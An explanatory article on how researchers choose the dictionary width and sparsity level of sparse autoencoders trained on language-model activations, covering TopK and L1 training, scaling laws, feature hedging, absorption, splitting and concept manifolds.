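# Choosing how many concepts a sparse autoencoder extracts: adaptive dictionary size and adaptive sparsity

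## The numbers that have to be chosen

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list learned in training. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one concept that the larger network uses. Before training, they have to choose the list's length, and usually also how many directions can be used at once, with no agreed formula for either number.

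### Why activations need decomposing

Inspecting single neurons in a neural network works only some of the time, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that the network uses, for example to represent "this text is in French".

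A space of 512 dimensions has room for 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A network with more features than that must let some of them overlap, so a readout of one feature also picks up a little of the features it overlaps with. This interference is tolerable if each feature is active on few inputs, because overlapping features are then seldom active at the same time. Superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions, therefore needs sparse features. Sparsity also gives researchers a chance of separating the features again.

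Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that older methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. That is too few to give each feature its own direction, so the list has to be overcomplete, meaning it has more entries than the space has dimensions. Shi and colleagues warn that the extra entries are candidates and may not be the model's features.

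*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), which documents a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses "latent" for a direction that an SAE has learned. A "feature" is something the language model is supposed to contain. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake a count of latents for a count of concepts.

### The autoencoder and its loss

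Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries. It might come from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, at one token of text. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder turns $x$ into a code $z$ with $n$ entries, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $x$. The encoder's half is

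$$z = \max\big(0,\; b_{\text{enc}} + W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

Taking the maximum with zero, entry by entry, replaces negative numbers with zero; the usual name for this operation is ReLU. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one latent. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column $v_i$ per latent, which is that latent's decoder direction, and the decoder adds the columns up:

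$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, v_i$$

The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a constant vector plus a sum of decoder directions, each scaled by how strongly its latent activates. The number of latents, $n$, is called the width or dictionary size. Because $n$ is the number of rows in one matrix and columns in the other, it must be chosen before training starts, and ordinary gradient descent never changes it.

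Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. Minimising this loss alone does not make the latents interpretable, because an SAE with more latents than dimensions can reconstruct $x$ well by using hundreds of latents at once, and the individual directions need not correspond to any concept.

The remedy is to make the code sparse, so that few latents are active on any one input. The number of active latents is called L0. Cunningham and colleagues hypothesize that if every activation is a sparse combination of unknown feature directions, a dictionary that reconstructs activations sparsely may contain, for each feature, a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. The loss contains only $x$ and the code, because the true directions are unknown.

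### A penalty or a rule

One way to get sparsity is to charge for activation. The L1 penalty adds the sum of the latents' activations to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the weight of total activation relative to reconstruction error in the loss. L0 then depends on that weight, the training and the data. It varies between inputs, and its mean varies between SAEs. A researcher who wants a mean L0 of 50 has to train SAEs at several values of $\lambda$ and see which value produces it.

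Gao and colleagues object that the penalty depends on the size of an activation as well as on whether it is non-zero, so it pushes every active latent towards zero, including those that should fire strongly. The penalty can also be reduced without any gain in sparsity, by halving all the activations and doubling the length of the decoder directions, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by holding each direction to a fixed length.

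The TopK rule drops the charge and imposes the count directly. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced it for images, and Gao and colleagues carried it over to language models:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Its basic loss is only reconstruction error. Makhzani and Frey wanted to guarantee sparsity for each input. Some earlier penalties kept every hidden unit rarely active across the data set, but still allowed a single input to activate many units at once.

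In a TopK SAE, $k$ is an upper limit on the number of active latents. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025, *AdaptiveK*) plotted this number for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model. It matched $k$ from 20 up to 320 but often fell short at 640, so the difference doesn't matter at ordinary settings.

| | L1 penalty on a ReLU code | TopK rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance | width, $\lambda$ | width, $k$ |
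| L0 on a given input | free | $k$ |
| Mean L0 | free, adjustable through $\lambda$ | $k$ |
| Latents that ever fire | free | free |

TopK makes SAEs easier to compare, since two of them can have exactly the same L0. But it also gives every input the same number of active latents, whether that input is a comma or part of a dense clause about biochemistry. Later designs let the number vary. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

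The choice of $k$ affects what the hidden units represent, as well as how much they compress the input. When Makhzani and Frey trained on handwritten digits with $k = 100$, the units picked up very local fragments of pen strokes. With $k = 40$ on the same data, the units picked up longer strokes, and a simple classifier performed better using them.

### Width, live latents and L0

A hypothetical SAE has a width of 16,384. Over a large sample of text, 12,000 of its latents fire at least once. These are the live latents, and the other 4,384 are dead. An average of 50 latents fire per token, so the mean L0 is 50.

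A single identity connects the counts. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, then

$$\text{mean L0} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Dead latents contribute nothing to the sum. The 12,000 live ones share a total of 50, so a typical live latent fires on about one token in 240 (some will fire far more often, some hardly ever). The firing rates absorb whatever changes elsewhere, which is why each count can move without the others:

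- Double the width to 32,768 and keep $k$ at 50. Mean L0 stays at 50. If all the new latents die, the live count stays at 12,000 too.
- Raise $k$ to 100 at the old width. The same 12,000 latents can carry the load by firing on one token in 120.
- Improve the training so that 4,000 dead latents come alive. The width is still 16,384 and mean L0 still 50, and the average live latent now fires on one token in 320.

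Mean L0 also doesn't show how the number of active latents varies between tokens. The mean is 50 if every token activates 50 latents, but also if half the tokens activate 20 and the other half activate 80. Whether a latent counts as live depends on the sample of tokens. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, which would wrongly exclude a latent for something that appears once in 100 million.

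An SAE's width can be much larger than its number of live latents. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive, so its width was almost three times its live count. In their own trials, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, while their full recipe kept the dead share to 7% in an SAE of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

The number of features in the model remains unknown, and none of these counts measures it. Shi and colleagues state that published widths describe fitted dictionaries, and that many latents in one dictionary probably overlap. The title of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, shows how easily "features" can be used to mean latents. They trained SAEs of up to about 65,000 latents at three sites in every layer of a 28-layer model, or roughly 5.5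 million latents for that model at the larger width. The "millions" in the title is presumably a total of this kind, which counts latents across many separate SAEs.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

An SAE can adapt to data in two ways. With per-input adaptivity, L0 varies from one input to the next, but the researcher fixes the width. With dictionary-size adaptivity, the total number of latents is determined from the data during training, either by inferring it or by adding or pruning latents.

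Most published "adaptive" SAEs adapt to each input, but their papers often claim benefits that only an adaptive dictionary size could fully provide. Yao and colleagues estimate how complex a text is and give complex texts a larger $k$, and in their abstract they write of "eliminating the burden of extensive hyperparameter tuning". Yet all their SAEs have 16,384 latents, whether the layer under study holds 5,000 features or 500,000. Their method does remove the need for a separate training run at each sparsity level, though they still set the lowest and highest permitted $k$ by hand (20 and 320).

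Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, train a small extra network that predicts $k$ for each input. They write that the method learns "exactly how many concepts are required" to reconstruct a given representation. Read narrowly, this claim is about each input separately, though it is easy to mistake for a claim about the dictionary size. The researcher still chooses the dictionary size, the maximum $k$ and a budget for the average $k$. A plain TopK SAE needs only a dictionary size and one $k$, so by this count SoftSAE has one more number to set.

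Work on the total size is rarer. *SOSAE* (Modi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) penalises each hidden unit according to its position in the layer as well as its magnitude. During training, the units at one end of the layer go silent, and the researcher can remove them without losing information. This replaces a grid search over hidden-layer sizes, so the method adapts dictionary size in the full sense. Its stated aim is an optimally compressed representation, but the units of a well-compressed code need not match a language model's features.

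### How people set the width today

Researchers choose the dictionary size mostly by convention, usually by taking a power of two or multiplying the dimension of the model's activations by a round number. Cunningham and colleagues defined the dictionary size as $R$ times the activation dimension and used $R = 2$ in their main interpretability comparison. For Pythia-70M, which has a 512-dimensional residual stream, this gives 1,024 latents.

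The multiples have grown since. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public suite of SAEs for the Qwen language models, sets the dictionary size to 16 times the model's hidden size by default. That gives about 32,000 latents for the smallest models and 80,000 for the largest dense one, with $k$ at 50 or 100. The suite also includes SAEs at 64 times the hidden size for two mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of their weights on each token. For these two models, the narrow SAEs have $k = 50$ and the wide ones $k = 100$, so a user who finds a wide one better cannot tell whether the larger dictionary or the larger $k$ is responsible.

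McDougall and colleagues used the same widths and sparsity targets for every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million parameters to 27 billion. At four depths in each model, they trained residual-stream SAEs with every combination of four widths (roughly 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million latents) and three target L0 values (10, 50 and 150). On the download page for one of these sets, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google generally recommends the 64k or 256k width with a medium L0, between 30 and 60, and suggests browsing the latents to get a feel for the difference.

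Two releases of sparse autoencoders for Qwen3-1.7B show how loosely these numbers are chosen, since they have no setting in common. The Qwen Team used 32,000 latents with $k$ of 50 or 100 for the base version of the model. He and colleagues used 16,000 or 65,000 latents with target L0 values of 80 and 160 for the instruction-tuned version.

After choosing a width, researchers usually train SAEs at several sparsity levels, plot reconstruction quality against L0, and pick a point on the curve. This is a reasonable way to compare SAEs of equal width, but not to choose the width. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck, so it reaches a lower error more easily whether or not its latents are any good. In the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could have a latent for every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction without explaining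 anything.

McDougall and colleagues report that reconstruction improves with SAE width and with L0, while automated interpretability scores change little. They also say that the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommends trying several widths to see which suits the task.

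That advice is reasonable, but it requires a task, and someone who wants to know which concepts a model uses may not have one. Choosing by reconstruction error will always favour more latents. Yet a wider dictionary can split a general latent into specific ones (feature splitting), or the general latent can fail to fire on some inputs because specific ones fire instead (absorption), while a dictionary that is too narrow mixes correlated features in one latent (hedging).

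## What goes wrong when the dictionary is too small or too large

A dictionary that is too narrow causes different faults in the latents than one that is too wide. Researchers identified most of these faults using toy models whose true features they had chosen, then looked for the same faults in SAEs for language models. They disagree about whether there is a right width for a language model at all.

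### Too few latents

An SAE with fewer latents than there are features has to leave some features out. Ideally it would drop the rarest and represent the rest cleanly. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that it often mixes features together instead. Their smallest toy model has two features, which are perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, and an SAE with one latent. Feature 1 is present in a quarter of the inputs, and what the latent learns depends on when feature 2 occurs:

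- Feature 2 occurs independently of feature 1. The latent matches feature 1 exactly.
- Feature 2 occurs only together with feature 1, in a fifth of the cases. The latent tilts towards feature 2 and ends up with about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1.
- Feature 2 can occur alone, but is twice as likely when feature 1 is present. The latent tilts in the same way under a weak L1 penalty and comes out clean under a strong one.
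- Feature 2 is half as likely when feature 1 is present. The latent tilts away from feature 2, and a stronger penalty doesn't help.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. It comes from the squared error, as a short calculation for one of their set-ups shows. Suppose that 30% of inputs contain only feature 1, 10% contain both features and the rest contain neither. The latent has the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, at an angle $\theta$ from feature 1 towards feature 2. Its expected squared error is

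$$E(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

At $\theta = 0$, the latent reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses feature 2 completely in the second, which gives an error of 0.1. At $\theta = 17^\circ$, the error is about 0.07. The larger angle slightly worsens reconstruction of the common inputs but improves reconstruction of the others by more, so training moves the latent away from the true feature.

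The damage is easy to overlook because a latent with a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1 still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with feature 1 (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular).

When features are merely correlated, widening the SAE solves the problem. With two latents for two features, the toy SAE recovers both exactly, even under the weak penalty that had produced hedging.

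Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging indirectly. If an old latent contains part of the direction of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the old one. They trained an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's small language models, for 250 million tokens. Then they added one latent and trained both the extended SAE and an unextended copy on the same further 250 million tokens. The new latent fired on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this new direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that web developers mainly use for such links. This matches the toy model's prediction for a general feature and a special case of it.

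A single new latent is weak evidence, but the researchers also ran the experiment with 64 new latents at a time, on SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. The resulting score was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536. L0 had only a minor effect on the score, although a badly chosen L0 can itself mix features. Part of the drop with width occurs because the score averages over all old latents, and 64 new ones enlarge a dictionary of 128 by 50% but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%. The more useful result is that old latents still moved at 65,536, which suggests that even this many latents are too few for a model of that size.

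### Too many latents

A wider SAE has room for more features, but some of the additional latents split an existing feature into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask) gives an example from GPT-2 Small. In an SAE with 768 latents, a single latent fired on weekdays. In one with 49,152, separate latents fired on Monday, Tuesday and so on, and the average of their directions was close to the direction of the original weekday latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) doesn't treat splitting as a fault in itself, since the narrower latents are easy to identify and may suit some purposes better than the broad one.

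Absorption is harder to notice. In one SAE the researchers examined, a latent seems to fire reliably on tokens that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". A latent for "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's does, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the first letter more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, switching it off had no significant effect.

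Sparsity explains the gap. The token "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can represent the token and its first letter with two active latents or combine them in one. Combining them gives the same reconstruction with fewer active latents (a lower L0). Someone who looked only at the main "starts with S" latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't register the first letter of "short".

Absorption can occur even when an SAE has no more latents than there are features. In a toy model with four features and four latents, the SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the general feature stopped firing wherever the latent for the specific one was active. Among Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the wider ones absorbed more, as did those with a lower L0. So if an SAE has a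 single latent for a feature and its special case, adding a second replaces hedging with absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, reduce absorption, but their narrow inner dictionaries hedge.

An SAE can also invent combinations of features without such a hierarchy. In an example that Chanin and colleagues take from Demian Till, an SAE learns a latent for "red triangle" in addition to those for "red" and "triangle". It can then represent a red triangle with one active latent instead of two, although the studied model has no separate feature for red triangles. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of features. Three colours and three shapes make six features and nine combinations, while ten of each make 20 features and 100 combinations. An SAE that has already found every feature could therefore still use more latents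 to lower its L0.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Toy models don't show how a real SAE uses its additional width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be broken down further. They compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 and a mean L0 between 35 and 44.

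Their first method, SAE stitching, moves latents from one SAE into another. They add a latent from the 1,536-wide SAE to the 768-wide one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had this information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sort them by a shortcut. A latent is novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. Otherwise it is a reconstruction latent. For two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B they lowered the threshold to 0.4. Bussmann and Leask give the counts for the smallest pair of GPT-2 SAEs:

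| Effect of adding one latent to the 768-wide SAE | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |
| Total | 657 | 879 |

By these counts, 43% of the latents in the larger SAE are novel and 57% are reconstruction latents, although Bussmann and Leask's own summary gives about 35% and 65%. The shortcut works well for novel latents but less well for reconstruction latents, since nearly a third of those also lower the error. One novel latent fires on "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

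Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE rather than be added alongside them. These swaps almost always lower L0, which suggests that reconstruction latents mainly make the code sparser. Leask and colleagues could move gradually from the 768-wide SAE to the 12,288-wide one by first adding the novel latents and then swapping in the reconstruction latents.

The error fell with every increase in width, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, and never levelled off as it might if the dictionary were complete. But when two SAEs had the same width, 94% of the latents in one had a match above 0.7 in the other. In these experiments, changing the width changed the latents much more than repeating the training did.

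### Latents made of other latents

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE, as a "red triangle" latent would resemble both "red" and "triangle". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE has 2,304 latents and was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. About four of its latents are active for each direction.

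The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E, among others. To check that such decompositions make sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model, the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. The researchers conclude that latents in wide SAEs are often compositions, and that no single width yields a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features.

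The first half of this conclusion is stronger than the second. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the remainder may contain whatever is specific to Einstein. Absorption would also produce similar decompositions. If the model has one feature for scientists and another for Einstein, an absorbing SAE adds the scientist direction to its Einstein latent, just as it added "starts with S" to "short", and a meta-SAE would then find it there. The experiment shows that latents are impure, but the model could still have its own Einstein feature. Leask and colleagues also note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

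### Does a true number exist?

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of $M$. They prove that no other dictionary can represent all activations exactly with fewer active entries per input, and that any dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs.

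The proof requires that features occur in every combination and at varied strengths. The colours and shapes example violates this condition because each object has exactly one colour and one shape. Nine latents for the combinations can therefore be sparser than six latents for the true features. Much of the dispute depends on how freely features combine in a real model, which nobody has measured.

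A second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small. With suitable sparsity, and if each feature sometimes occurs without the other, such a dictionary approximately recovers the most common features, and a larger one adds the next most common. A further theorem extends this, with an adjustment, to general features and their special cases. The two positions lead to different expectations:

| As the width grows | A true set of features exists | The right number depends on the purpose |
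|---|---|---|
| Latents of a small SAE | many reappear in every larger SAE | many give way to finer or combined latents |
| General latents that have split | return once the SAE is wide enough | need not return |
| Additional latents | the next most common features | partly new information, partly recombination |
| Natural end point | $M$ latents | none |

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in their SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs for different collections of text, 26% to 59% of latents matched. They also measured how well the SAEs recovered general and specific concepts in three hierarchies, including geography and biological species. At every level of these hierarchies, recovery was best at one of the two largest widths. Recovery of a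 general concept sometimes worsened with width and then improved, so a latent that has split may reappear in a larger SAE.

These results count against the idea that wider SAEs merely split concepts into smaller pieces. However, they come from embedding models, not from the inner layers of a model that generates text, and they don't estimate $M$, which Peng and colleagues expect to be very large. Matches between SAEs show that latents are stable, but SAEs trained with the same objective could share the same errors. A latent that hedges as in the toy model, with a similarity of 0.97, would pass most matching tests.

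Stitching doesn't settle the matter, because both sides expect a wider SAE to contain novel latents. Leask and colleagues have more direct evidence for choosing the width by purpose. When they used single latents to classify texts in eight datasets, the relation between width and accuracy varied by dataset. They also switched off the latents for one concept and checked whether the model's other concepts stayed intact. Wider SAEs tended to do worse on this test. Even so, there could be a true number of features that isn't the best width for every job.

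Knowing the true number of features might not help much either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a synthetic test with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. Three of the four SAE types recovered almost none of the features, although they explained around 70% of the variance. TopK recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally frequent, but when frequencies varied, every type recovered only the most frequent features. This fits the order in which Peng and colleagues predict features are learned, but not their hope that a large enough SAE recovers the rest.

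Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports an even worse outcome for nested features. None of 200 training runs recovered the full dictionary, and none merged features the way theory predicts for the lowest possible loss. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but their latents typically lay far from any true feature. Their codes were about ten times denser than the true ones, so enforcing more sparsity might have changed the result. The runs also covered only ten of 165 planned settings. Still, arguments about the best possible dictionary may not apply to the one that training produces.

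### Concepts that are not single directions

Both positions in their simplest form treat a feature as one direction, but the weekday latents suggest a different structure. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activations for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, lie on smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. When the researchers moved an activation along a manifold, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly, so the model appears to use the shape.

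An SAE can represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that span the space containing it, or with many latents that tile it, each covering one part. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs usually mix the two poorly. They also note that many different tilings can cover the same manifold equally well, which may be one reason separate training runs produce different latents.

Tiling matters for the choice of width because it can use up latents without finding any new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocation. If feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

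$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{with } \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$, and $N$ is the width. One latent is enough for a feature that is a single direction and is either present or absent. The best use of $N$ latents is then to give one to each of the $N$ most common features, as in the theory of Peng and colleagues. If a feature is a manifold, each further latent may still lower the loss a little, and if the manifold is common, that small gain can outweigh the gain from using the latent for a rare new feature.

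How bad this gets depends on two exponents. Suppose that $p_i$ falls with frequency rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. If $\beta$ is smaller, that number grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which the most common feature is a manifold and every other feature is a single direction. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining latents went to the manifold. All 100 million could be live, so counting live latents would not reveal the problem.

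Whether real SAEs behave like this is an open question. In tests on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss fell slowly, with $\beta$ near 0.05, and was still falling beyond 10,000 latents. But when the strength of the feature also varied, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. Heavy tiling should also leave many latents with almost identical neighbours, but they found few of these in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

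By that rule, a circle of weekdays, which lies in a two-dimensional plane, needs about four latents. An SAE could also represent it with one weekday latent or seven day latents. Concepts of this kind may therefore have no true number of latents, even if there is a true number of concepts. Bhalla and colleagues propose counting groups of latents instead, by searching for latents that tend to fire together or exclude each other. On synthetic data, the groups matched the true manifolds. On real SAEs, the search also found some plausible manifolds, but the researchers call it unreliable because many latents in those SAEs respond to a mixture of things.

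## Setting sparsity and dictionary size together

An SAE's width and L0 work best when chosen together, because the benefit of a wider dictionary depends on how many latents can fire, and the right number of active latents depends on how many features the dictionary can hold. Choosing the width first and then L0, without revisiting either, is simpler, but it works badly.

### One scaling law for both numbers

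In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with many combinations of width $n$ and active count $k$ on activations from GPT-4. They fitted a single formula to the reconstruction error. Rearranged, and with their constants rounded, it is

$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-a(k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

Here $L$ is the squared error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation. The first term is the part of the error that a wider dictionary can reduce. The second is a floor, the error that would remain at a given $k$ however wide the dictionary became. The exponent $a(k)$ sets how fast the reducible part falls as the width grows, and it depends on $k$ (the logarithm is natural):

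$$a(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \log k$$

The part with $\log k$ is the interaction between the two numbers. If its coefficient were zero, doubling the width would cut the reducible error by the same percentage at every $k$. Because the coefficient is positive, extra width helps more when more latents can fire:

| $k$ | Width exponent $a(k)$ | Cut in reducible error from doubling the width | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
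| 10 | 0.114 | 8% | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.181 | 12% | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.240 | 15% | 0.17 |

With these constants, doubling $k$ also helps more in a wider dictionary, cutting the reducible error by about 10% at a width of 16,384 and by about 20% at a width of a million.

The law holds only while $k$ is far below the dimension of the activations, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that dimension. In that range, and at any ordinary width, the predicted error falls whenever $n$ or $k$ rises, so the formula has no minimum that a researcher could use to choose them. It also doesn't measure whether the latents match the model's features.

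*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) may report an extreme case of the interaction, since width had no measurable effect on the error in its sparsest SAEs. But many latents in those SAEs were still dead when training ended, so much of the extra width may never have been used.

Gao and colleagues fitted their law at one layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of it to each of the 68 layers in two Gemma 2 models, using 844 public SAEs. The width exponent differed greatly between layers and was low in the middle and final ones. It was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value near five sixths of the way through. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues attribute the variation to the shape of the activations. In their test on 150 synthetic manifolds, the number of dimensions mainly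 determined how fast the error fell with width, and the curvature mainly determined how much error was left at the largest width. The Gemma fits are rough, because most layers had SAEs of only two widths and the length of training varied with width. Still, they are a reason to check a good combination of width and $k$ again before using it at another layer.

### How L1 and TopK respond to more latents

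Widening an L1 SAE while keeping the penalty weight $\lambda$ fixed can raise or lower L0. Latents that carry information the narrower SAE lacked raise it, while specific latents that each replace several general ones lower it. A comparison of two widths at the same $\lambda$ may therefore also reflect a difference in L0.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes the relation between the penalty weight and L0 as nonlinear and dependent on the model. To train L1 and JumpReLU SAEs at a chosen L0, the paper uses a controller that adjusts the weight automatically during training. The controller raises the weight slightly when the running average of L0 is above the target and lowers it when the average is below.

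A TopK SAE needs no controller to hold sparsity steady as the dictionary grows, because the researcher sets $k$ directly. However many latents are added, only $k$ can be active on each input. Gao and colleagues found that at an L0 of 128, reconstruction error fell faster with width under TopK than under an L1 penalty. But keeping $k$ fixed helps only if the same value still suits the wider dictionary.

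Both methods can also reward an SAE for merging features that occur together. For example, two perpendicular features might each have strength 1, with 40% of inputs containing only feature 1, 40% containing both, and 20% containing neither.

- With an L1 penalty, two clean latents cost $2\lambda$ when both features are present. One latent pointing halfway between the features can reconstruct the pair with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which costs only $1.41\lambda$.
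- With TopK and $k = 1$, two clean latents lose one feature whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.4. An SAE with one latent for feature 1 and another for the pair reconstructs every input exactly.

At $k = 2$, the clean latents also reconstruct every input exactly, so merging no longer lowers the TopK error. Merging still lowers the L1 penalty at any positive $\lambda$. For TopK, then, whether merging lowers the error depends largely on whether $k$ is at least as large as the number of features present.

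### What a wrong L0 does to the latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in their ICML paper *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value. In a toy model, this value is the average number of features present in an input, which they call the true L0.

Their main toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them and a true L0 of 11. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, exactly enough for all the features, at three settings:

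| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent mixes several features, and those for common features are the worst |
| 11 | every latent matches one feature |
| 18 | some latents mix features, but many are still correct |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used a smaller model with five features and a true L0 of 2. They initialized an SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each gained a positive component of it. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component, and when there was no correlation, they gained neither. Negative correlations are very common in language, so the researchers expect, for example, a latent for French poetry that contains a little of "not Harry Potter".

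This is a form of feature hedging, but here the SAE has a latent for every feature and can't use enough of them at once. If an input contains 11 features and only five latents fire, mixed latents include an estimate of the other six features, which clean latents leave out. In the 50-feature model at an L0 of 5, the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained one. Every latent that fires can reduce the error by including such an estimate, so the damage affects all of them.

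Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that if some inputs contain more than $k$ features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training would move away from it wherever it started. The proof covers a simplified SAE without bias terms, in which latents always tilt towards the missing feature, so it doesn't explain the negative pieces or why uncorrelated features stayed clean. The bias in a real SAE probably explains both, because it can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so the latents only have to correct for inputs where the feature is more or less likely than average.

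An L0 that is too high creates no comparable pressure. The correct latents already reconstruct the input, so changing them gains little. But the spare activations allow other dictionaries to reconstruct the input about as well, and training may settle on one of those.

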